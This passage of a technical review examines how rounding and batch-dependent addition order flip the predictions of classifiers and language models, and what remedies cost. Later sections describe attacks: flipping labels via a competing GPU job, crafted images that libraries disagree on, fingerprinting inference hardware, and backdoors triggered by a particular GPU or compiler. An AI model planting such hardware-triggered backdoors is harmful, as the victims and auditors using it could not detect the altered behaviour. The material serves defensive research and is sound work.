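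When the rounding scale depended on the whole batch, swapping the neighboring texts changed 8 of 384 GPT-2 labels in batches of 8, and 14 of 384 in batches of 256. Larger batches are more likely to contain an extreme value, which could explain the increase, but the difference could also be due to chance. At most 1 of 192 BERT labels changed in any condition. A smaller test compared this kind of scale with one fixed before the server started, and the fixed scale made the results bitwise identical regardless of the neighboring texts. The label changes come from rounding that depends on the other texts in the batch, not from the order of addition.

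Converting a model to 8 bits can change far more labels than the other inputs in the batch do. Khan and Tiwari found that PyTorch's dynamic 8-bit mode changed 30% of their encoder's decisions on a CPU, and that leaving one type of layer in fp32 reduced this to 2.9%. A few very large values in that layer probably make the rounding coarser for all the others.

Kasa and colleagues also measured the effect of a common migration, from an fp32 service on a GPU to an 8-bit service on a CPU. It changed about 0.3% of labels for the discriminative classifier. For the generative one, it changed 5.6% on average and up to 39% for the worst model. Moving from GPU to CPU while keeping fp32 changed none of 128 labels for either design, which agrees with Rane's result for photographs. Nearly all of the effect therefore seems to come from the 8-bit arithmetic.

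### Remedies as tests of the cause

Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition fixed, so if that order causes the bf16 flips, they should remove the flips without any change to the format, parameters or texts. When Kasa and colleagues tried these kernels on 64 texts, the logits became bitwise identical across batch sizes in both fp32 and bf16, and the two bf16 flips disappeared. Two flips are few, but the bitwise match on all 64 texts is strong evidence that the order of addition caused them.

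Suzuki (2026) did a similar test on a much larger model in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. Gemma 4 31B judged whether medical device documents satisfied a given requirement while eight programs sent requests at once. With ordinary kernels, the label varied for 5 of 70 prompts. With batch-invariant kernels, all 350 outputs were byte-identical. Because the model writes a reason and quotations along with its label, one different word can affect everything after it, so the rate of 5 in 70 is not comparable with the rates for classifiers that make a single pass.

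The price depends on the workload:

- For the classifiers of Kasa and colleagues, batch-invariant kernels took about as long as ordinary ones at batch size 1, and 1.3 to 1.5 times as long in large batches.
- Suzuki's concurrent run took 18% longer.
- In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026), the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, reached 0.81 times the normal throughput when the model scored existing text, which is close to what a classifier does. With 32 concurrent requests, it fell to 0.55 times.
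- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese language model, describes purpose-built batch-invariant kernels with negligible overhead.

The extra cost thus seems to depend heavily on how well engineers have tuned the kernels, and it may shrink.

Switching to batch-invariant kernels can itself change labels. At the same batch size, ordinary and batch-invariant kernels gave bf16 logits that differed by up to 0.219, and 2 of 64 labels from the generative classifier differed. An operator who switches an existing classifier to batch-invariant kernels should expect a few labels to change once and then remain stable.

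Recomputing only the doubtful predictions takes less computation. Kasa and colleagues ran a GPT-2 classifier in bf16 with batches of 32 and compared its labels with those from a slower reference that used fp32 and a batch size of 1. They used 547 film reviews to choose a cutoff for the gap between the two highest probabilities, then applied it to 1,274 others. They recomputed 286 of these (22%), including all 44 whose labels differed from the reference. The true share of changed labels that this method misses could still be as high as 6.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

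Recomputation is a weaker test of the cause than the kernels, because the reference differs in number format as well as batch size. The 44 flips (3.5% of the reviews) therefore do not measure the effect of batch size alone, but they do confirm that the flips were among the predictions with narrow gaps. Recomputation was also inefficient, since 242 of the 286 recomputed labels stayed the same.

Many services act on a probability instead of a label, for example by hiding a comment only if its score for "abusive" exceeds 0.8. Decisions can then change for texts that score near 0.8, even when the gap between the classes is wide. In the same experiment, Kasa and colleagues used a separate rule to recompute the 4% of reviews closest to such a cutoff, which caught 18 of the 21 changed decisions.

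### Small models and larger ones

Most of the evidence on batch size comes from small networks that Kasa and colleagues trained from scratch and ran on one type of GPU, the NVIDIA L40S. They used the pretrained models mainly to study padding, and they did not test a production server such as vLLM. Their test sets don't reflect the mix of easy and hard texts that a real service receives.

Changing the batch size flipped an average of 0.019% of labels across the 158 retained classifiers and several number formats. More than 90% of the combinations of classifier and setting had no flips, while in the worst combination 5.2% of labels flipped. Among models of comparable accuracy, the rate rose with model size, from 0.00075% for the smallest to 0.036% for the largest, a 47-fold increase. One likely reason is that the smallest networks mostly add up 64 to 256 terms at a time, and a GPU may add so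 few terms in the same order at every batch size.

Changing the number format altered 3.7% of labels in the small models but only 0.57% in the large ones, which were more confident, so greater size doesn't make every kind of flip more common. Higher confidence widens the margins, but a larger model's longer sums and additional layers increase the disturbance. Because these effects oppose each other, the flip rate of a much larger classifier can't be extrapolated from these three sizes.

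Larger models can also show bigger shifts in fp32. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) measures a reward model, a network that grades a language model's answers. Its scores in batches of 1 and 8 were bit-identical on a CPU but differed by up to 0.0016 on a GPU. If a classifier's logits moved that much, its prediction could flip for any text with a margin below 0.0032.

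## Next-token choices in language models

A language model that writes text is also a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. The model uses the text so far to compute a logit for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, the program adds the token with the highest logit and runs the model again on the longer text. Nothing in this procedure is random, so in theory the same prompt always gets the same answer. But a 500-token answer takes 500 classifications, and hardware nondeterminism could change any of them.

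### One flip changes the rest of the text

A flip in a single-pass text classifier affects one label, but a flipped token in a language model becomes part of the input for every later choice. Because the model is then classifying a different text, its later choices could differ even in exact arithmetic, so they don't count as flips in the sense used here. The share of answers that differ therefore greatly overstates how often rounding changes a single decision.

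If each choice flips independently with probability p, the chance that an answer of L tokens contains at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) gave a small language model 256 school mathematics questions in bf16, with batch sizes of 1 and 32. Between the two batch sizes, 197 of about 30,000 token choices (0.65%) flipped, but 53.8% of the answers differed. This is close to the 54% that the formula gives for answers of 119 tokens, the average length in the test.

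Thinking Machines found an even larger contrast. At temperature 0, the company sent Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, in Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". So 0.8% of the answers took the less common option at that token, but 92% of the complete answers differed from the most common one.

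In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then at a rate that made the server batch them. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for almost none between the first difference and the second. The answers were compared position by position, so a single inserted word would misalign any identical wording after it. The number of matching tokens after the first difference therefore doesn't measure how much the meaning changed.

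Rounding errors do not seem to build up from one token to the next. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and reuses them for later tokens. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, compared the keys and values from a batched run with those from a reference run. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference stayed flat until the first flipped token and then jumped more than 40-fold. When they corrected only the flipped tokens and the keys and values stored at those positions, every complete answer matched the reference. The four models they tested this way needed an average of 0.93 to 2.35 corrections per answer, so a few flips accounted for all the differences in the text.

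### How server load changes the order of addition

In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines argued that language models give varying answers because server load varies, not because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. The load determines the batch size and therefore the order of addition. The forward pass of a typical model contains no atomic additions, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests computes exactly the same results.

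The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on batch size because the GPU divides its work among many multiprocessors. In a large batch, each multiprocessor can compute whole sums for its own part of the output. In a small batch, some would be idle, so the software may split each long sum among several of them and add the partial totals at the end. This can happen in the model's three main operations that involve sums: matrix multiplication, attention, and the normalization that rescales each token's numbers.

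In attention, the sum runs over the earlier tokens. If there are 1,000 of them and the software splits the sum into four pieces, each piece usually covers 250 tokens, but the number of pieces may change with the load. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, it always splits the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

Some ordinary kernels are already batch-invariant. Gond and colleagues list the usual matrix multiplication and normalization kernels as sensitive to batch size, but not the attention kernel FlashAttention-3 when it is set not to split its sums. According to *Detent* (2026), many fast kernels are batch-invariant, and when these are used, the batch affects a request only by changing which kernel the software selects.

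A test at batch size 1 (one request at a time) supports the claim that the forward pass is repeatable. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) had language models carry out 80 tasks with software tools. In all ten configurations, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported log-probability, as long as the server computed each prompt from scratch.

When a prompt begins the same way as an earlier one, most servers by default reuse the keys and values stored for the shared part. The model then processes fewer tokens at once, which can change the order in which it adds numbers, even at batch size 1. With 16-bit parameters, Qwen2.5-7B took a different course in 37.4% of tasks depending on whether the server reused stored values. Each method gave identical results on repeated runs when the researchers restored the stored values to the same state. A server's load and the values it has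 stored from earlier requests are therefore both hidden conditions that can change an answer.

### Counting flips in a fixed text

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty gave Qwen2.5-0.5B finished passages and recorded which token it ranked first at each position. They never added the model's choices to the text, so a change in the top-ranked token at one position could not affect later positions. They ran each passage alone twice, using the second run as a control, and then ran it in a batch. The model ranked the same token first at every position in both solo runs.

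In fp16, increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 flipped 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19%), all among the 1,405 with a margin below 0.05. None of the other 31,235 flipped, which makes sense because no margin changed by more than 0.086 and most of their margins were much wider.

They then repeated the test in three number formats on an NVIDIA L4. The fp16 count changed to 45, probably because the earlier test used an older GPU, the T4.

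| Format | Standard deviation of the change in margin | Smallest nonzero change | Flips in 32,640 choices | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.000012 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0% |
| fp16 | 0.0105 | 0.0078 | 45 | 0.14% |
| bf16 | 0.0837 | 0.0625 | 320 | 0.98% |

The standard deviation was 7.9 times as large in bf16 as in fp16, and there were 7.1 times as many flips. This is compatible with bf16's rounding steps being eight times as large.

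In Yashwanth's test of a single matrix multiplication, the standard deviation only about doubled between the same two formats, because the coarser format made changes larger but rarer. In a full network, small differences in early layers spread to most later values, so changes are probably common in both formats and differ mainly in size.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also report exact scaling between fp16 and fp32 by a factor of 8,192, but this is only the ratio of the rounding steps. The standard deviation fell only about 870-fold from fp16 to fp32, because a typical disturbance was about 13 rounding steps in fp32 and little more than one in fp16. The benefit of fp32 is therefore smaller than the factor of 8,192 suggests, though still very large.

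The variation disappeared for some combinations of text length and batch size. In bf16, with 512-token passages, no margin changed at batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. With 320 or 384 tokens, about 54% of margins changed at batch sizes of 8 and 16, but none did at 32. With 256 or 288 tokens, more than half changed at every batch size. For some matrix dimensions, the software presumably selects kernels that add in the same order for a single passage and for a batch. Someone who tested only 512-token passages would wrongly conclude that the model was batch-invariant.

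Flips also depend on the hardware and software. On an Apple computer, the same operation gave bit-identical results at the shapes and formats that produced flips on NVIDIA GPUs. A published flip rate is hard to interpret without the text length, the batch size and the GPU.

### A test of the flip-rate formula

These measurements make it possible to test the approximation that the flip rate is the density of margins at zero times the mean size of the disturbance, divided by two. In the first test, 1,405 of 32,640 margins were below 0.05, which is a density of about 0.86 per logit. The study gives the standard deviation of the disturbance and not its mean size. The mean size can't be larger than the standard deviation when the average disturbance is about zero, so using the standard deviation gives an upper estimate:

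- fp16: 0.86 × 0.0105 ÷ 2 = 0.45%, against 0.14% measured
- bf16: 0.86 × 0.0837 ÷ 2 = 3.6%, against 0.98% measured

The formula predicts the ratio between the formats fairly well, but both estimates are more than three times too high. Much of the excess comes from using the standard deviation of the disturbances rather than their mean size. About half of the disturbances in each format were exactly zero. If the rest were roughly normal, the mean size would be 0.56 standard deviations, and the estimates would fall to 0.26% and 2.0%.

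Disturbances were also somewhat smaller where the model was uncertain. Their standard deviation among the choices with the most near-ties was 0.81 times that among the choices with the fewest. In the study, a flip means that the runner-up overtakes the leader, so a disturbance that only makes them equal doesn't count. With such coarse steps, this could remove about another third of the expected flips. Together, these corrections give about 0.14% and 1.1%. The corrections depend on guesses about the shape of the distribution, so some of this close agreement is probably luck.

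For fp32, even the uncorrected formula predicts only 0.17 flips in 32,640 choices, so finding none was likely even if fp32 choices can flip.

### Flip rates in larger models

Chu and colleagues measured flips in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, running in bf16 on mathematics and programming tasks. They counted only up to the first difference in each answer, because later mismatches could result from the changed text. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of token choices flipped. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%.

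Their reference run used batch-invariant kernels, so some of these flips may come from the change of kernel rather than the batch size. The rates are still similar to the 0.98% for the much smaller Qwen model.

Most flips swapped two top-ranked tokens. In four of the five models, the alternative token was always among the top three. In the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, the alternative ranked below 50th in about 10% of flips. Rounding could cause such a flip only if dozens of tokens had similar logits.

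Rechecking every choice with a margin below 8 still left 2.5% of that model's answers different from the reference. This is puzzling because its largest measured logit change was 3.88, so by the rule m ≤ 2e no choice with a margin above 7.8 should have flipped. Either the calibration runs missed some larger logit changes or some of the mismatches had another cause.

Confident choices are unlikely to change because the top token's logit is well ahead of the others, not because the logits are more stable. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times on four models and four types of accelerator, while varying the other prompts processed alongside them. In bf16, token probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, whereas the logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities.

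Under softmax, a small change in logits changes the probabilities most when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. With only two candidates, a small change d in the gap between their logits changes the leading token's probability p by about p(1 − p)d. That is 0.25d when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01d when p is 0.99.

Fu and colleagues conclude that numerical variation is similar across models, so models that are more often confident should be more stable. That similarity may not hold generally. In the calibration runs by Chu and colleagues, the median of the largest logit change ranged from 0.25 in one model to 1.66 in another.

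### Twelve combinations of hardware and batch size

Benchmark scores can change as well. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The number of GPUs matters because each one computes part of a sum, and the parts are then added together.

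The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The accuracy figures are standard deviations across the 12 combinations. For answer length, the researchers calculated the standard deviation for each problem and then averaged them.

| | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME'24, percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
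| Accuracy on MATH500, percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Answer length on AIME'24, tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Answer length on MATH500, tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |

One AIME problem counts for 3.3 percentage points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, more than 90% of the problems received at least two different answer texts in bf16, but accuracy varied by only about one point. Either most of the changed texts reached the same result, or gains and losses largely cancelled out.

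In fp32, the texts differed for only 2.2% of the MATH500 problems, which is roughly what we would expect from the per-token rates. Chu and colleagues found a flip rate of 1.16% for the same model and benchmark in bf16. If disturbances are about 7,000 times smaller in fp32, as they were in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rate falls to about 1.7 in a million. A 4,000-token answer would then have a 0.7% chance of differing between two combinations, and a higher chance of differing among all 12.

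One of their examples shows a typical near-tie. In one bf16 run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a margin of 0.125 logits, which is a single bf16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

Choosing a particular batch size does not reliably reduce the variation. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches, Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batch sizes of 2 and 64. Yuan and colleagues also saw more variation with four GPUs than with two, particularly in bf16.

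### Removing the flips

When Thinking Machines repeated its Feynman experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. As with the text classifiers, this suggests that changes in the order of addition caused the earlier differences.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, reran 55 cases whose labels, such as refusal or compliance, had previously changed with the batch setting. Of these, 22 flipped with ordinary kernels and none with batch-invariant ones. Because Kadadekar selected cases that had already changed, the result shows the cause of these flips but not how often they occur in general.

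Batch invariance can make text generation much slower. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of them required a deterministic answer, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. *Detent* reports that, in larger tests, deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as normal mode in SGLang, a popular serving program, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM. Its own method keeps the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and prevents the batch from affecting which kernel the software selects.

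Another method is to keep the ordinary kernels and check the resulting token choices. Gond and colleagues recompute every token in a fixed order and go back to the last matching token if they find a difference. Chu and colleagues check only choices with narrow margins. For Llama-3.1-8B, they had to check 18.6% of choices to make every test answer match the reference. This added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for checking every token. They set the margin threshold from test runs, so a flip at a wider margin could still go undetected.

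Training can make near-ties less common. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned their small model with a penalty for narrow margins, which reduced the flips on the school mathematics questions from 197 to 128 and the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The penalty made narrow margins rarer but did not reduce the rounding disturbances, and the remaining flips occurred at the same median margin as before, 0.125.

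## Flips that someone arranges

A prediction flips only if the margin is narrow and the rounding difference is large enough to overcome it. With ordinary inputs, both depend on chance, but an attacker can arrange either one. Researchers have done this by disturbing the order of addition from outside, constructing inputs that lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, and altering a model so that the boundary passes next to an ordinary input.

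### A competing job on the same GPU

Shanmugavelu and colleagues flipped a classifier's predictions without changing the input or the model. While the classifier was making predictions, they ran a second program that multiplied matrices on the same GPU. The two programs competed for the same processors, which changed the order of the classifier's atomic additions.

The attacker must be able to run jobs on the victim's GPU, which can happen when several cloud customers share one. The attacker also needs to see the labels, because a matrix size that works has to be found by trial and error. Each search ran for 100 rounds of 1,000 predictions, so attacking a single input took up to 100,000 predictions. The researchers then measured success in 1,000 new runs, which is a fair test because the size that did best in a long search may have done so partly by luck.

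On the linear classifier from the dot-product experiment, the attack produced the desired label in at least 82.7% of runs. An input exactly on the boundary probably gets that label in about half of ordinary runs, because the rounding errors fall on both sides of zero. The attack's gain over ordinary runs is larger for inputs slightly further from the boundary. The attack no longer worked at a distance of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, where the simulated orders also produced no flips.

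The 82.7% is surprisingly high if it applies to every input up to that distance. No error in 1,000 ordinary runs exceeded about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. For inputs near that distance, the competing job would therefore have to produce errors more than twice that size in four out of five runs.

For graph networks, Shanmugavelu and colleagues set the success threshold at 75% of passes. They call this choice arbitrary, but the results depend heavily on it. With a threshold of 85%, the attack was ineffective, so the successful attacks must have worked in between 75% and 85% of passes. With a threshold of 20% or less, the attack always worked.

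The GraphSAGE table shows that, under the workload, the model misclassified an average of about two papers in 500 that it classified correctly in all 10,000 ordinary passes. The workload therefore seems to have made these errors occur in three passes out of four.

The attack relies on atomic additions, so it should not affect most image and text classifiers once they are running. A competing job could still affect them at the start of a session if the software times several convolution algorithms and picks the fastest.

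### How much the order changed

Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested how a competing job affects the order of addition. They recorded the order in which blocks of threads added their totals to a sum, with and without a large matrix multiplication running alongside. They used 20 lists of a million fp64 numbers and ran each test ten times. They compared the orders using Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical orders.

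On a GH200, pairs of ordinary runs had a τ between 0.31 and 0.70, most often about 0.66. An ordinary run paired with a run that included the matrix multiplication had a τ between 0.32 and 0.73, with a mean of 0.67. By this measure, the two kinds of run resembled each other about as closely as ordinary runs resembled one another. However, the distribution had one peak without the matrix multiplication and two with it. On a V100, the values were less spread out, but the matrix multiplication again produced several peaks.

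The researchers conclude that other workloads significantly influence the order and expand the range of possible orders. The extra peaks suggest an influence, but the range of τ on the GH200 hardly grew. Kendall's τ also measures only how similar two orders are, not which orders occur, so a workload could make one harmful order much more common without noticeably changing τ. Recording the order during the passes that gave a wrong label would show whether this happened in the attack.

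NVIDIA lets users divide a GH200 into as many as seven partitions that work like separate GPUs. In tests of six configurations, the order varied less on small partitions than on large ones. One likely reason is that a small partition runs fewer blocks at a time, so fewer can overtake one another. Limiting the GPU's power, which slows its clock, made no significant difference.

Nobody can yet calculate which workload will flip a given input. The best matrix size varied erratically from input to input, and Shanmugavelu and colleagues say they can't explain this because they lack tools for examining the GPU's scheduler. An old version of NVIDIA's programming guide says only that blocks can run in any order, concurrently or one after another. In *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management*, Bakita and Anderson attribute flaws in three GPU management methods largely to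 incomplete information about how the hardware works.

Gilman, Ogden and colleagues (2020) worked out some of the scheduler's rules through experiments on three older generations of GPU, reported in *Demystifying the Placement Policies of the NVIDIA GPU Thread Block Scheduler*. They found that the scheduler chooses a multiprocessor for the next block based on the resources free on it, rather than taking the multiprocessors in turn. A competing job uses some of those resources, so it can change where and when the classifier's blocks run. The generations tested include the V100's, but the H100 and GH200 are newer.

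### Images that divide two libraries

An attacker who can't run jobs on the victim's GPU may still be able to choose the input. In a 2025 paper, Möller and colleagues constructed images that the same model labels differently depending on its linear-algebra library, the software that multiplies its matrices. They call these Chimera examples. Such an image could pass a check on a developer's computer and get a different label in production.

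The attacker needs a copy of the model and access to the victim's libraries. The method changes an ordinary test image until it is close to a decision boundary. It then runs the model with both libraries and adjusts the image toward a different class for each, which keeps it near the boundary until the two labels differ. Both libraries receive the same finished image, which differs from the original.

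The image also has to be valid, with each color value a whole number from 0 to 255. For a bright pixel, neighboring values are about 66,000 ULPs apart in fp32, so nobody can change a pixel by just a few ULPs. But even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, each with its own effect on the scores, and combining many coarse changes can shift the margin by a very small amount.

Möller and colleagues tested six libraries in pairs. They used 1,024 starting images per pair, or 128 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All the models ran in fp32 with a batch size of 1. The table shows the share of starting images for which the search succeeded.

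| Images and network | Two CPU libraries | CPU library and NVIDIA's GPU library |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), two dense layers | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNetV2-S | 27–44% | 100% |

The researchers attribute the high GPU figures to convolutions. The CPU libraries all appear to use PyTorch's default convolution code and to differ only in the final dense layers, while the GPU has its own convolution code. The Fashion-MNIST results fit this explanation, because that network has no convolutions and the GPU library is no easier to separate from the others.

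The order of addition may not be the only cause. The GPU was an RTX 3090, on which PyTorch allows TF32 in fp32 convolutions by default. The paper specifies floats with 23 fraction bits but does not mention turning TF32 off. If TF32 was active, the GPU results partly reflect its lower precision. The effect would not appear in the Fashion-MNIST results, because the default applies only to convolutions.

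Simpler searches were much less successful. One repeatedly halves the distance between two images from different classes, one uses an earlier method for finding inputs that identify a CPU, and one is an ordinary search for the smallest change that makes a classifier err.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, CPU libraries | CIFAR-10, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling toward two classes | 19.19% | 13.61% | 95.26% |
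| Finding inputs that identify a CPU | 0% | 1.41% | 67.38% |
| Halving the distance | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 18.14% |
| Smallest change that causes an error | 0% | 0% | 1.76% |

Part of the advantage comes from rounding the image to valid values before calculating each step. Without this, the search found less than half as many examples for the CPU libraries on CIFAR-10. Rounding only at the end can move an image past the narrow region where the libraries disagree.

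Möller and colleagues estimated the size of these regions by adding random changes to the images they had found and checking whether the labels still differed. The regions rarely extended beyond 100 ULPs between CPU libraries, but some reached 100,000 ULPs between CPU and GPU on CIFAR-10. The paper's conclusion instead gives an upper limit of 10,000. For a bright pixel, 100 ULPs is less than a six-hundredth of the gap between neighboring color values, while 100,000 ULPs is about one and a half gaps. The widest regions are large enough to contain many valid images, which helps explain why the search nearly always succeeded against the GPU.

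### Noise with a secret key

As a defense, Möller and colleagues add a little noise to every input before the model processes it. A random-number generator computes the noise from the input and a secret key, so the same input always gets the same noise and predictions stay repeatable. An attacker without the key can't predict where the noise will move a carefully placed image. The noise reached 1,000 ULPs for Fashion-MNIST and 100,000 for CIFAR-10, in line with the largest regions they had found.

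They tested this against an attacker who knew everything except the key and practiced with a different one. The attack's success rate fell from 19.2% to 0% on Fashion-MNIST, from 95.3% to 0% on CIFAR-10 between CPU and GPU, and from 18.0% to 0.7% on CIFAR-10 between CPU libraries. The 18.0% conflicts with the 13.6% given in the comparison of search methods. The results for the ten individual CPU pairs average 13.7%, so 13.6% is probably correct. The noise did not reduce test accuracy.

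Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs, was less effective. It reduced the attack's success by 30–40%, and a longer search partly reversed that reduction.

Keyed noise doesn't make the libraries agree, so it should do little to reduce accidental flips. It moves some ordinary inputs out of regions where the libraries disagree and others into them, which leaves the expected flip rate about the same. Every device must also use the same key, because different keys would add different noise to the same image, and noise of 100,000 ULPs is far larger than most rounding differences.

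In *Even the smallest number can make a big difference*, an article from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, group leader Konrad Rieck says the weakness "cannot be easily eliminated". He expects the defense to make attacks significantly harder in practice.

### Questions that identify the hardware

An attacker who wants two systems to give different predictions on the same input has to know which systems the victim uses. For language models, ordinary-looking questions can reveal this. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) sent prompts to 30 combinations of serving software, attention code and GPU. Many of the prompts were yes-or-no questions from an existing benchmark, so the attacker could select inputs without altering them.

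One question was whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On an A100, Qwen2.5-7B gave "No" a probability of 62% and "Yes" 38%. On an H100 with the same serving software but different attention code, the two answers were equally likely. With other serving software on an H100, "Yes" led by 56% to 44%. In logits, these results are a lead of 0.5 for "No", an exact tie, and a lead of 0.25 for "Yes". Such round numbers suggest that the logits were stored in a coarse 16-bit format.

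At temperature 0, a program could identify the serving software, the attention code and the GPU type without error from the answers to as few as 113 prompts. It only had to match these answers to ones recorded in advance from the same 30 systems, but the result shows that all 30 could be told apart by their text alone. When the models chose words with some randomness, the program still identified the GPU type in 58–78% of cases on average, depending on the temperature, compared with 33% for guessing.

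The attacker must know the model and its system prompt and have working copies of the candidate systems for comparison. Wimbauer and colleagues consider this infeasible for proprietary systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Models altered to divide two GPUs

An attacker who supplies the model can arrange a flip without changing the input. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that a chosen photograph gets one label on one GPU and a different label on another. Both GPUs run the same altered parameters, so this is a flip in the usual sense. They picked the photographs at random from ImageNet's training images. The attacker must be able to change the parameters before the victim installs the model, for example by posting it on a download site, and must know which GPUs the victim uses.

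The attack builds on small differences that already exist between GPUs' results. In one example, a calculation that should give exactly 1 came out one fp32 step below 1 on an A100 and 16 steps below on an H100. The attack first adjusts the model until the photograph's two highest logits are almost equal. It then tries many small modifications until the two GPUs give different predictions. Some only rearrange the model's parameters, which changes the order of addition but not the result in exact arithmetic. Others change a few bits.

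The researchers made 100 attempts for each pair of five NVIDIA GPUs, counting a partition of an A100 as a separate device. The table gives each device's average success rate over its four pairings in fp32.

| Device | Vision transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| A100 | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| A100 partition | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| A40 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
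| Quadro RTX 6000 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

On ResNet-18, the A100 and its partition gave bit-identical results, so no attempt could separate them. The attack succeeded every time on each device's other three pairings, which is why both devices average 75%. On the other two networks, the partition changed the rounding and the attack worked.

In the 16-bit formats, the A100 and its partition seem to have differed very slightly on ResNet-18 too. Their average success rate was 75.75% in fp16 and 75.5% in bf16, while every other device averaged 100%. This implies that 3 of 100 attempts on this pair succeeded in fp16 and 2 in bf16.

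The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the change. The alteration may still have changed the predicted labels of some other photographs.

A test on the vision transformer measured the effect of each step of the attack. Moving the decision boundary close to the photograph alone made the GPUs disagree in 56% of cases. Adding the rearrangements raised this to 90%. Since rearranging the parameters would not change the model's output in exact arithmetic, the increase is strong evidence that rounding caused the additional flips. Using both kinds of modification gave 96%.

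Attacks with more demanding goals worked less reliably. When attacks targeted several photographs in one model, the success rate stayed above 50% for up to four photographs and dropped sharply beyond that. Making a single device disagree with all the others worked in 90–99% of attempts for most combinations of model and device, but in only 64–69% for the vision transformer on the H100, A40 and RTX 6000.

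Möller and colleagues also tried several defenses. Changing the batch size left the success rate near 100%, cut it to around 50% or 20%, or reduced it almost to zero, depending on the model and GPUs. Running the fp32 models partly in 16-bit arithmetic left 10–25% of the flips in place. Noise of up to 1,000 ULPs had little effect, but larger noise quickly reduced the success rate. The most effective defense was a little more training, since the near-ties are so narrow that almost any change to the parameters destroys them. A single step on ordinary images left 6% of the flips in the vision transformer, 0.3% in ResNet-18 and none in EfficientNet.

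An attacker can also use a compiler, which converts a trained model into faster code, in place of a second GPU. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) altered image classifiers so that a small pattern in a picture had no effect before compilation but determined the label afterward. The attacker therefore has to control both the model and the input. Compilers can also combine some parameters in advance, so reordered sums are not the only cause of the changed labels.

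### Success rates and ordinary flip rates

A success rate of 95% means that in 95% of searches, the attacker eventually found an image whose prediction flipped, not that 95% of images flip. A search counts as a success if it finds even one such image. A search for a Chimera example can take thousands of steps, each with a new version of the image, and an attack on a model can try more than 1,500 altered versions.

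On CIFAR-10, with the same network and the same CPU and GPU libraries, the success rate was 1.76%, 18%, 67% or 95%, depending only on the search method. The flip rate for ordinary photographs was the same in all four cases, because neither the network nor the libraries changed, so we can't infer it from the success rates.

How often flips happen by accident depends on how common near-ties are among ordinary inputs. These attacks create near-ties deliberately, so their results don't measure how common they are otherwise. Möller and colleagues write that numerical deviations "rarely influence class predictions". Rane likewise found no flips between CPU and GPU in fp32 on ordinary photographs.

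Chen and colleagues tested altered and unaltered models with the same compilers and hardware. After compilation, the altered models gave the attacker's label to between 96.6% and 100% of pictures with the pattern. For unaltered models and ordinary test images, compilation changed at most 6 labels in 10,000, with an average of about 1.7 across the 36 combinations of model, compiler and hardware.

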